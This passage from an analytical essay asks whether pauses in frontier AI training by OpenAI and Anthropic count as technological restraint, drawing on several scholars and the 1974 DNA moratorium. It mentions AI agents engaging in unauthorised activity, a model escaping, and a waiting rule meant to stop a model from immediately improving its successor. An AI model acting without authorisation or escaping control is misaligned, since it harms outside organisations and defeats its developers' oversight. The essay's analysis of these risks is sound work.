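The three pauses are deliberate delays, not technological restraint by Maas's definition, because neither company withheld its next model indefinitely. They also fall short of Grace's standard of drastically slower progress, although Anthropic's comes closer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

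Six weeks looks smaller beside how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, UNN reports. If the speed exactly doubled, a year with six weeks lost would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year without that help:

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8.

This overstates the loss, because Anthropic delayed one stage of training and not all its research.

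The pauses probably meet AI Impacts' looser standard, which counts partial resistance. The companies gave up time in a valuable race, and the danger to others was real, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But the companies were also protecting themselves. An escaped model could expose OpenAI to lawsuits, and anyone who stole Anthropic's weights would have the company's most valuable property.

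Carlsmith would call Anthropic's delay "burning a lead", in which a developer uses its head start to work on safety. A company acting alone that wants to stay ahead can't pause for much longer than its lead, which means months at most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's race towards superintelligence, meant to set a good example, encourages others to race too.

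The closest precedent on the lists is the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the biologists paused their own work for a matter of months, but they stopped as a field, whereas the two companies paused at different times while their competitors carried on. The biologists also had much less money at stake. Grace had suggested that research is easier to slow when no one stands to make a fortune from it soon, yet Anthropic announced its delay in the same month that it sold shares to the public.

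Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that a model can't immediately start improving its successor. The rule applies to every new model and has no end date, so it could outlast any of the pauses. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter one to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and would postpone pretraining again if its safety work was not far enough along by January.
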